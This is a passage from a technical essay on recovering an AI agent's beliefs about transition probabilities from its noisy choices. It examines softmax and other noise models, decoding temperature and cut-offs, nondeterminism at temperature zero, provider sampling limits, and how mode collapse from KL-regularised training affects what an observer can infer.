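Economists usually solve this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct and then inferring the rewards. An observer who knows the rewards can instead infer the beliefs. If the observer also knows β and the weight on future rewards, each difference in value gives an equation for the believed transition probabilities. One reward still gives too few equations, so the observer needs either more goals or a restriction on the form of the beliefs. The single-trial either-or goal is the easiest case because the reward is success, there is no discounting, and the one equation has one unknown.

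*Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) shows how to recover beliefs and rewards together, assuming that the analyst knows the noise distribution and the discount factor (the weight on future rewards). If a person's decisions end at a fixed date, such as retirement, the choice probabilities change as the date approaches while the beliefs stay the same. Each period therefore gives the analyst new equations for the same unknown beliefs. If there is no final date, the method requires an extra variable that affects the reward linearly and whose dynamics the analyst knows.

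The assumption about noise is hard to avoid. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that this kind of data can't identify the noise distribution, and *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) follows them in treating it as known. An observer of an AI agent has an advantage over most economists, because the observer sets the goals and can include some with known chances of success.

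### Mistakes that reveal rewards

Studies of reward inference have found that noise has the same advantage there as in the repair example. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) consider an agent with two actions. The first has a reward that is a positive whole number, and the second has a reward of 0. A rational agent always takes the first action, whatever its reward, so its behaviour doesn't reveal that reward. A softmax agent takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × reward)), which is different for every reward, so the reward can be identified from the exact probability.

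When the frequencies have to be estimated from samples, the advantage shrinks quickly as the reward grows. At β = 1, the agent takes the worse action 27% of the time if the reward is 1 and 12% of the time if it is 2, so a few dozen samples are often enough to tell the two rewards apart. Telling a reward of 10 from a reward of 11 takes far more samples, because the agent takes the worse action only about once in 22,000 choices in the first case and once in 60,000 in the second.

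Chan and colleagues also simulated several kinds of irrational agent in 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer knew how each agent's choices deviated from rationality. With enough data, every kind except one based on loss aversion revealed more about its reward than the rational agent did, at some strength of irrationality. The most informative agent overestimated the chance of good outcomes, so systematic errors can reveal even more than random ones.

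Mistakes are informative when they depend on the quantity the observer wants to know. One driving simulation varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much it cared about speed, so telling them apart required 2 bits. A driver that planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, because it sometimes went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead revealed less than 0.01 bits, because it merged in much the same way under all four rewards.

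### When the noise model is wrong

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume softmax noise when the simulated person had some other bias. The inferred rewards were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the far reward can't be worth much more. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming softmax.

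Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if the agent is softmax and the observer is wrong only about β, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. This is because it equals the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, up to differences that don't affect behaviour. They also proved that an observer who assumes a softmax agent can make no other error about the agent and still be sure of the right ranking.

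Even an error in β harms estimates of transition probabilities. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which policy is better, but estimating that a repair works 40% of the time when it works 30% of the time gives a false prediction.

Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who only wants to know which actions are best. This observer can safely assume softmax as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The switching point similarly relies on the agent picking the better branch more than half the time.

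They also prove that a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, for softmax and every other model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward. Their proof uses rewards so close to zero that the agent is almost indifferent between all its actions, and they suggest that an observer could reasonably rule out such rewards.

### One data set, several answers

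The choice of noise model can matter more than the sample size. Suppose that in 1,000 replies to the single-trial query, the robot bets on success 168 times. Here are four ways to interpret this:

| Noise model | How the robot chooses | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform lapses | Picks at random 34% of the time, otherwise takes the better branch | Anything below 0.5 |
| Softmax, β = 4 | Responds to the difference between the chances | 0.30 |
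| Random utility with normal noise | Adds normal noise to each branch's chance and takes the higher total | 0.28 |
| Matching | Picks each branch in proportion to its chance | 0.17 |

In a *random utility* model, the agent adds noise to each option's value and takes the highest total. Softmax is the special case with Gumbel noise. The normal noise in the table has the same spread as the softmax noise, and the two estimates are close. The lapsing robot makes the same number of mistakes whether the branches are nearly equal or far apart, so its frequencies reveal no more than a noiseless choice would. The standard error under softmax is 0.011, much smaller than the difference between the softmax and matching estimates.

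Even a few lapses can distort estimates from an otherwise correct model. Suppose the robot chooses by softmax with β = 10 and p is 0.3, but it picks at random 5% of the time. An observer who ignores the lapses will estimate p at about 0.34. With β = 4 the estimate is 0.31, because the robot already makes many mistakes and the lapses increase them by a smaller proportion. So an observer who relies on frequencies can also get a less biased estimate from a fairly noisy robot.

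No analysis of a single frequency can show which model is right, but frequencies at several thresholds can. In the running example with 20 trials and p = 0.35, the probabilities of turning left are:

| Threshold k | Lapses (20% random picks) | Softmax, β = 4 | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
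| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The lapsing robot's probability jumps at the switching point and is flat on either side. The softmax robot's probability rises in a steep curve, and the matching robot's rises more gradually. All three robots switch at 7, so an observer who uses only the switching point gets the same estimate of p from each.

An observer can also use the frequencies without a formula for the noise. The observer first measures how often the robot bets on a successful repair, then offers it pairs of lotteries with known chances x and 1 − x, adjusting x until the robot picks the first lottery as often as it bet on a successful repair. If the frequencies match at x = 0.3, then p is 0.3, whether the robot is softmax or matching. (For the lapsing robot, every x below 0.5 matches.) The method requires the robot to treat known and unknown chances alike. If the robot is noisier when it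 judges its own repairs than when it reads a stated chance, the estimate will be too close to ½.

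## What does temperature do to a language model's choices?

Suppose a language model steers the robot and answers each either-or goal with the word "left" or "right". Its operator can change how random these choices are by changing the decoding temperature T. If the answer is a single token, changing T affects how often the model picks each branch but not which branch it picks more often. If the model reasons before it answers, changing T can also affect which branch it picks more often.

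### A choice of one token

Let z_L and z_R be the model's scores for "left" and "right". With softmax sampling,

ln[P(left) / P(right)] = (z_L − z_R) / T.

The temperature T is positive, so dividing the difference between two words' scores by T doesn't change its sign. The model is therefore more likely to choose the word with the higher score at every temperature, and the switching point doesn't move.

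In the running example (p = 0.35, n = 20), suppose the gap in scores is five times the difference between the branches' chances of success. The probability of turning left is then:

| Threshold k | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1 |

The switching point is 7 in every column, but finding it takes fewer samples at a lower temperature. By Hoeffding's inequality, an observer who accepts a 1% risk of a wrong majority at threshold 6 needs about 220 samples at T = 2, 60 at T = 1 and 20 at T = 0.5. An observer who wants to use the frequencies themselves may prefer a higher temperature, because the model then chooses the worse branch more often.

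Repeating the query at several temperatures doesn't reveal anything new about p, because multiplying the log-odds by T gives the same gap in scores each time.

### When the model reasons first

Suppose the model writes some reasoning before it answers. It has three possible opening steps, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to answer A and the other two always lead to answer B. At T = 1 the model answers B 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the first opening, so the answer is always A.

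At other temperatures, the probability of A is 0.4^(1/T) / (0.4^(1/T) + 2 × 0.3^(1/T)):

| Temperature | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

B loses its majority when the temperature falls below about 0.42. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely opening even more likely, and B's support was split between two less likely ones.

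Greedy decoding can move the switching point. Suppose the first opening makes the model underestimate its skill at repairs, so that it turns left from threshold 5 onwards, while the other two make it turn left from thresholds 7 and 8 respectively. At T = 1, the model turns left 40% of the time at thresholds 5 and 6 and 70% at 7, so the switching point is 7 and the estimate of p is 0.325. With greedy decoding, the switching point is 5 and the estimate is 0.225.

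Temperature also changes the model's competence. At T = 1, if its later moves add no regret, the model's regret is highest at threshold 5, where it is about 0.27. With greedy decoding, its regret at that threshold is 0.67. Sampling makes the model a better agent in this example, but greedy decoding would have been better if the most likely opening had been the accurate one.

As noted earlier, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning that might come before it:

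P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning),

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning traces. Temperature affects both factors. An observer who reads the answer's probability after a single trace sees only the second one. At threshold 6, the probability of "left" would be close to 1 after the first opening and close to 0 after either of the others. The true figure is 0.4, but each reading on its own would suggest an almost deterministic agent. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, avoided reading token scores after a reasoning trace for this reason. They counted sampled answers instead.

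### Why temperature is not choice sensitivity

It is tempting to treat 1/T as the choice sensitivity β, since the two occupy the same place in the softmax formula. But T divides token scores, while β multiplies differences in value. To see how they are related, suppose that for a one-token choice

z_L − z_R = w × d + b,

where d is the difference between the branches' chances of success, w measures how strongly the scores respond to it, and b stands for everything else that affects them. If b is zero, β equals w/T. Halving the temperature therefore doubles β, but an observer who knows T still has to find w.

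Often b won't be zero. A language model first learns to predict text, so a token's score at first measures how often similar texts continue with that token. "Repair" might score highly because it is a common word in writing about broken machines. Later training shifts the scores towards better answers, but nothing makes them proportional to the chance of success.

Gu and colleagues ran a test that can distinguish a language model's sampling from a softmax over value. They asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9, each with equal probability. No digit is a better answer than any other, so an agent that chose by such a softmax would pick each one 10% of the time, whatever its β. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, favoured 5 and 7 at temperatures of both 0.2 and 2.0. Statistical tests rejected a uniform distribution at all seven temperatures the researchers tried between 0 and 2. Higher temperatures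 brought the frequencies closer to uniform, but the samples still failed the tests at temperatures between 2.5 and 10. The models also often failed to put their answer in the required format, because temperature affects every token of a reply, not only the one that expresses the choice.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove b either, since T divides the whole gap, including b. In the earlier example with β = 1, a bias of 0.5 towards "left" moved the switching point from 7 to 6. At T = 0.1 the switching point is still 6, so the replies are just as misleading, though they look much more decisive because the model now turns left there 97% of the time.

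### Cut-offs

Many decoders discard unlikely tokens before they sample. A *top-k* cut-off keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. A *top-p* cut-off keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. In an example from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the decoder discards the third token and samples from the first two.

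When a choice takes one token, a cut-off doesn't change which branch is preferred, but it can ruin an estimate based on frequencies. With top-p at 0.95, the worse of two branches is never sampled if its probability is 5% or less. For a softmax robot with β = 4 that bets on a single repair attempt, this happens when p is below about 0.13 or above about 0.87. The observer can't distinguish the values within either range, however many samples they take.

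When the model reasons before answering, a cut-off can reverse the majority, just as a low temperature can. In the example with three openings, keeping only the two most likely tokens removes one of the openings that lead to B, which raises the probability of A from 40% to 57%.

Cut-offs also affect the moves after the first one. Random later moves were harmless in the earlier argument only because every action kept some positive probability. If the model rarely picks the only action that leads back to the broken machine, a cut-off may remove that action. The robot then never finishes its trials, and the observer can no longer assume low regret.

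### Bias towards a label or a position

Part of b comes from how the observer writes the prompt. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose uniformly from the list "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models tended to choose "up". When the researchers changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models tended to choose "left" and "right". So they seem to have preferred the middle of the list rather than any particular word.

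Swapping the labels, as described earlier, corrects such a bias only if the model's choices are random enough. Suppose that at T = 1 the log-odds of the "at most k" branch would be 1 without any bias, and the word "left" adds 2. When "left" marks that branch, the log-odds are 3 and the model picks the branch 95% of the time. When "right" marks it, the log-odds are −1 and the model picks it 27% of the time. The average log-odds are 1, which is correct. (Averaging the two frequencies gives 61% instead of the correct 73%. This understates the strength of the preference but still shows its direction.)

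With greedy decoding, the same model answers "left" both times. The observer learns that the bias is stronger than the preference but can't tell which branch the model prefers, though they could from samples at T = 1.

An observer can account for label and position biases together by posing each query in four versions, covering both ways of assigning the two words to the branches and both orders of listing the branches. If the two biases simply add to the log-odds, three measurements are enough to find the three unknowns (the preference and the two biases), and the fourth can test that assumption. The test is worthwhile because a model that reasons may respond to a changed prompt in more complicated ways.

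### Several wordings of one action

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which don't always correspond one-to-one with actions. Suppose the robot's model answers "repair" with probability 0.30, "fix" with probability 0.25 and "fetch" with probability 0.45. "Repair" and "fix" mean the same thing, so the model chooses to repair the machine 55% of the time. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 reduces this to 43%. Greedy decoding would always choose "fetch", because it is the most likely single word.

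The opposite problem occurs when different actions begin with the same token. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", where the probability of the first token, "move", doesn't show which way the agent will go.

Asking for a single letter avoids both problems, although the model may favor certain letters regardless of what they stand for. Otherwise, the observer can sample whole replies and count them by meaning. The observer can also add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each choice, but some wordings may be missing if the provider lists only the most likely tokens.

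### Why replies vary at temperature zero

Many services return different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding should make a model deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced this mainly to how servers group requests.

Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the token scores for one user's prompt vary slightly with other users' traffic. If the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which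 one scores higher, and the rest of the text then differs.

The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix was slow at first, and a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds with it, compared with 26 without. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation for SGLang, a program for running open-weight models.

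*The Great Pretender* (2026) later found that the problem varies by model and by prompt. It sent each prompt ten times at temperature zero to two of Anthropic's commercial models. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's choice would probably change less often than its exact wording, because two replies can differ by a word and still reach the same answer.

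For an observer who asks for one token, this variation is mostly harmless. Rounding changes the reply only when the two scores are nearly tied, and if the scores track the branches' chances, either branch is then almost as good. The variation matters more for reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead these models to quite different chains of thought and affect their accuracy. The number and type of chips affect the results, as does the batch size.

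An observer should therefore treat a model at temperature zero as stochastic unless they control the software that runs it. The frequencies of its choices are hard to interpret because they depend on how often server traffic changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the softmax formula doesn't describe that. Requests sent at the same moment may also share a batch size and get the same rounding, so the samples may not be independent. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests measuring how much each token's probability varies between runs at T = 1. For someone recovering a world model, this would show which choices are close enough for rounding to matter.

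### What outsiders can set and see in late 2026

The leading providers have largely withdrawn these controls. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, callers must leave out temperature, top-p and token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Callers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, so they can never use these options with either model. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

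Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells callers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and describes no way to read token probabilities. Both models always reason, and asking them in the prompt not to deliberate doesn't reliably work at medium effort or above. Callers also can't write the beginning of the model's reply or force it to use a particular tool, which were two ways of making the next token express a choice. Claude Opus 5 can still run without reasoning but has the same restrictions on sampling settings.

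AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, gives exact sampling limits for an earlier model, Fable 5. Temperature must be 1.0 or unset, and top-p must be at least 0.99 or unset. This suggests that the model samples at T = 1 with almost no cut-off.

Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini in July 2026, and Firebase now lists all three as unsupported on the latest general-use models. Requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can include these settings without causing an error, even though the settings have no effect, as the software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out. An investigator could therefore ask for temperature zero, receive ordinary samples, and mistake them for the choices of a deterministic agent. Sending the same prompt many times would show whether the replies vary, but some variation can occur even at a true zero, as the Feynman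 test shows.

For the strongest of these models, an outside investigator can still choose the prompts and count the answers, which is enough to find a switching point by majority vote, with labels and positions swapped. The result describes the model at the provider's settings, which is how most people use it. But the investigator can't lower the temperature to reduce the number of samples needed, and has to pay for the reasoning behind each one. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If each reply used 2,000 tokens, the 1,155 samples in the earlier calculation for one transition would cost about $90, and the 6.1 million samples for the whole environment would cost about $490,000.

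Estimates that rely on frequencies are harder to justify, because the investigator doesn't know β and can't change it by a known factor. The investigator can still offer lotteries with known chances, as described earlier.

Turning reasoning off restores the temperature setting and the token probabilities on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But the model follows a different policy without reasoning, and it may be much worse at judging whether 7 successes in 20 attempts are likely, so its choices might fail the competence assumption even if the reasoning model's choices satisfy it. With an open-weight model, the investigator can keep the reasoning, set any temperature, read every token's probability and use software that makes greedy decoding reproducible. But the probability of the final answer is still an average over reasoning traces, and the investigator has to estimate that average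 by sampling.

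## What does mode collapse do to the evidence?

Whoever runs a model can undo a low temperature by raising it, but training changes the token scores themselves. In *mode collapse*, a trained model's outputs concentrate on a few answers. After a collapse, the robot might give the same reply to a query 999 times in 1,000. If that reply is always the better branch, the observer's work is easier. If it is "left" whatever the threshold, the observer learns nothing about p from the replies.

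### What reward training aims for

Developers often finish a language model with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer earns a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model's policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers. (Most papers write β for the weight λ, but β already stands for choice sensitivity.)

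Suppose the only answers are "left" and "right", with average rewards V_L and V_R. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

ln[π(left)/π(right)] = ln[π_ref(left)/π_ref(right)] + (V_L − V_R)/λ.

For any number of answers, the optimum is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ), where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards.

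If the robot earns 1 for meeting its goal and 0 otherwise, the average reward of a branch is its chance of success. For two branches with chances of 0.65 and 0.35, the optimal policy picks the better one this often:

| Penalty weight λ | Equal reference odds | Reference odds of 9 to 1 for the worse branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 98% |

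With equal reference odds, the split is 57% to 43% at λ = 1 and about 400 to 1 at λ = 0.05. Developers usually work at the lower end of this range. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical weights between 0.01 and 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers a weight of 0.001, which it describes as commonly used. At that weight, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The paper concludes that the objective itself produces collapse, and that better optimisation won't prevent it.

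*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes the opposite, that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. Both are right about the formula, but an observer who counts samples can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁴³ from zero.

At a decoding temperature of 1, an optimally trained model is a softmax agent with choice sensitivity 1/λ and a bias equal to the reference model's log-odds. This holds only for the kinds of prompt that training covered, and few developers will have trained a model on either-or goals about repairs.

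### An inherited preference for one answer

The last column of the table shows how the reference model can mislead the observer. At λ = 0.2, the gap of 0.3 in success multiplies the odds of the better branch by e^1.5, or about 4.5. That isn't enough to overcome odds of 9 to 1 against it, so the model picks the worse branch about two times in three. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the preference flips when λ equals the gap in reward divided by the gap in reference log-probabilities. For these branches, that is 0.3/ln 9, or about 0.14.

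In the running example (p = 0.35, n = 20), suppose the reference model favours the word "left" by 9 to 1 at every threshold. At λ = 1, the trained model turns left at every threshold. At λ = 0.2 it switches direction at 6, and at λ = 0.05 it switches at 7, which is correct. A weaker penalty therefore makes the choices more extreme and the switching point more accurate. Lowering the decoding temperature doesn't make the switching point more accurate, because it magnifies the bias too.

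When two answers earn the same reward, their odds in the optimal policy equal the reference odds at every λ. Real training often shifts the odds further towards one answer. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Without their correction, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

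West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar pattern in models trained for general use. They asked several versions of Llama-3.1 for random integers from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 from each. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, slightly favoured 7. Four versions with further training favoured 7 much more, and their divergence from a uniform distribution was roughly ten times as large or more. The researchers also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see their move probabilities. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost a net 15 rounds per hundred, and Meta's instruction-trained version lost a net 50.

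This amplification has several possible explanations. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) attributes it to finite samples. In theory, the penalised objective raises the probability of every correct answer, but training on small batches favours the answers that the model already gives often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward objective itself creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure.

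The reward can also favour familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer text that base models find likely, even when the answers are equally correct. If this preference adds a × ln π_ref(y) to the reward, the optimal policy raises the reference odds to the power 1 + a/λ. When a equals λ, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1 before accounting for success. In the example with success chances of 0.65 and 0.35, if a is above about 0.14, no value of λ makes the model prefer the better branch.

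### Where models lose their diversity

Much of the narrowing happens before reinforcement learning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published it at every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

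| Version | Change after imitating examples | Change after preference training | Change after reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think version was first trained to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning texts from two other models, and this accounts for most of its loss of diversity. RL-Zero was trained without this step and kept nearly all its diversity. The formula for reward training can't explain the loss from imitation, which involves no reward. A strong preference in a model trained this way may have been copied from the models it imitated.

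Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing of the correct answers. On the programming test HumanEval, less than 10% remained.

Training can also leave a model too diverse. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-trained models with people by calculating how often two independent answers to the same question match. On three large opinion surveys, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from people in the same demographic group. But on programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than people did. Fine-tuning on human answers reduced both differences. After about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio of the model's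 match rate to the human rate was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey.

A realistic amount of variety still doesn't make choice frequencies informative about p. When a model reproduces a survey's 60–40 split, the split reflects how people answered, not which answer is more likely to achieve a goal. Some remedies for collapse would even remove evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely. If the threshold were a 0.3 chance of success, a model trained this way would split evenly between branches with chances of 0.65 and 0.35, and the observer could no longer tell which was better.

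None of these experiments tested choices between branches with known chances of success, so they bear only indirectly on extraction. Extraction depends on what determines the remaining answers.

### When collapse helps the observer

If a model collapses onto the better branch, it behaves almost like the deterministic agent in the original theorem. In the running example with equal reference odds and λ = 0.05, the robot turns left 3% of the time at threshold 6 and 98% of the time at threshold 7. A binary search with one sample at each of its five thresholds finds the correct switching point 95% of the time. At λ = 1, the same search finds it only 8% of the time.

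The observer loses the information in the frequencies, as with any agent that makes few mistakes, but can make up for this by asking about more thresholds or deeper goals.

### When the choice no longer depends on the goal

A robot that turns left at every threshold has no switching point, so the upward scan of Algorithm 1 would stop immediately and estimate p as 0.025. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot's regret is 0.95 at threshold 3, but an observer who assumed the robot was competent without checking wouldn't notice the problem.

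In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately produced this kind of collapse. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where one answer expressed, say, individualism and the other collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, then told the models which side to follow. At first the models could follow either instruction. As training continued, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer even when told to follow the other.

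The models also became worse at identifying which answer expressed which value. After brief training on that identification task alone, the Llama models could follow both instructions on over 90% of questions, up from near zero, and their default answers mostly stayed the same. The researchers note that the two tasks have similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. Even so, the result is a reason not to conclude from a fixed answer that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, which may be easy to restore.

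The majority choice can also stay the same while its probability changes. With reference odds of 9 to 1 for "left" and λ = 1, the robot in the running example favours left at every threshold, but the share of left turns rises from 78% at threshold 3 to 96% at threshold 10. A majority vote discards this difference. The observer can recover it from the frequencies, or by swapping the labels and averaging the log-odds.

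### When only the route narrows

A model can also settle on a few ways of doing a task. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that after training on problems with checkable answers, models often succeed more on the first attempt but are less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts. Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the majority of 16 answers to school mathematics problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, but the Think version's by only 0.4. The Think version's answers were already right 93% of the time and nearly identical.

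This kind of collapse is a serious problem for an observer who can only watch. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, if the robot's usual route passes through six states, the observer never sees a choice in the other 14. Those 14 states account for 1,400 of the 2,000 transition probabilities.

An observer who sets the queries can ask about any of those transitions, even if the robot would rarely have gone there by itself. But the robot must still be competent on the goals those queries test, and it may have had little training away from its usual route.

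Narrow reasoning can also make the majority answer wrong, and an observer who draws more samples then becomes more certain of the mistake. Karouzos and colleagues found that majority voting lowered accuracy for every model they tested on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### A test for informative collapse

The observer can test whether a collapsed model's choices are informative by changing the goal and seeing whether the choices change. Two thresholds are enough to start with. In 20 trials, "at most 0 successes" is unlikely and "at most 19" is likely, unless p is below about 3% or above about 97%. The observer poses each goal repeatedly, swaps the labels half the time, and records how often the model picks the "at most" branch.

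Information theory gives a way to score the result. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use a standard identity to study the reasoning of language-model agents:

total entropy = mutual information + average entropy within each prompt.

Entropy measures how varied the outputs are, and mutual information measures how much they depend on the prompt. For four invented robots that face the two goals equally often:

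| Robot | Picks "at most 0" | Picks "at most 19" | Total entropy (bits) | Entropy within each goal | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better branch | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks "at most" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| λ = 1, reference odds of 9 to 1 for "at most" | 77% | 96% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

The first two robots look equally collapsed to an observer who repeats a single query, but only the first one's choices are informative. The coin-flipper's choices look diverse but are uninformative. With ten samples per goal, an observer can easily tell the first three robots apart, and about 50 per goal will usually show that the fourth robot's choices depend on the threshold.

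Wang and colleagues found that mutual information also tracked performance better than entropy did. Its correlation with final task performance was 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. However, they measured the text of the agents' reasoning, which can depend on the prompt just by repeating its numbers, so the final choice is safer to measure for extraction.

A robot can pass this test and still ignore p, for example by always switching at 10 out of 20, whichever transition the goal concerns. So the observer should also compare two transitions with clearly different probabilities, such as flipping a light switch that nearly always works and rolling a six. If the switching point stays the same, the robot is using a rule of thumb about the numbers in the prompt.

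### Comparing the trained model with its reference

An observer who can read both models' probabilities may be able to remove the inherited preference altogether. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

V_L − V_R = λ × {ln[π(left)/π(right)] − ln[π_ref(left)/π_ref(right)]}.

In the earlier example with λ = 0.2, the trained model favours the worse branch by about 2 to 1 and the reference model favours it by 9 to 1. The log-odds are 0.7 and 2.2. Their difference, −1.5, multiplied by 0.2 gives −0.3, which is the correct gap in success, even though a majority vote would have picked the wrong branch. The two chances of success add up to 1, so they must be 0.35 and 0.65. The observer can then solve the binomial formula for p from a single threshold.

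If λ is unknown, we can find it using a goal whose outcome is guaranteed. "At most 20 successes in 20 trials" always succeeds and "more than 20" never does, so their success probabilities differ by 1 and the difference in log-odds is 1/λ.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) provides some evidence that these log-ratios carry usable information about rewards. The paper uses the log-ratios of already trained models to predict the policy that training on a new reward would produce. When the new reward was a combination of old ones, the predicted policies achieved most of the gain in reward from actual training, often with errors no larger than the difference between two training runs. But among 20 small models trained on different rewards, the log-ratios varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did, so some differences in reward apparently had little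 effect on the policies.

The method requires token scores from both models for the same text. Olmo 3's developers have published the model at each stage, so anyone can make the comparison. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because their providers don't offer the reference model. Sampling is a poor substitute when one answer is rare. For models that reason, the observer can compare complete texts, including the reasoning, by adding up the log-ratios of their tokens. This avoids averaging over all possible reasoning, but small errors accumulate. A consistent error of 0.01 per token becomes 20 over a text of 2,000 tokens, far more than the 1.5 in the example.

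Even with full access, the log-ratio measures differences in value only if training had the assumed form, and there are several ways it might not have:

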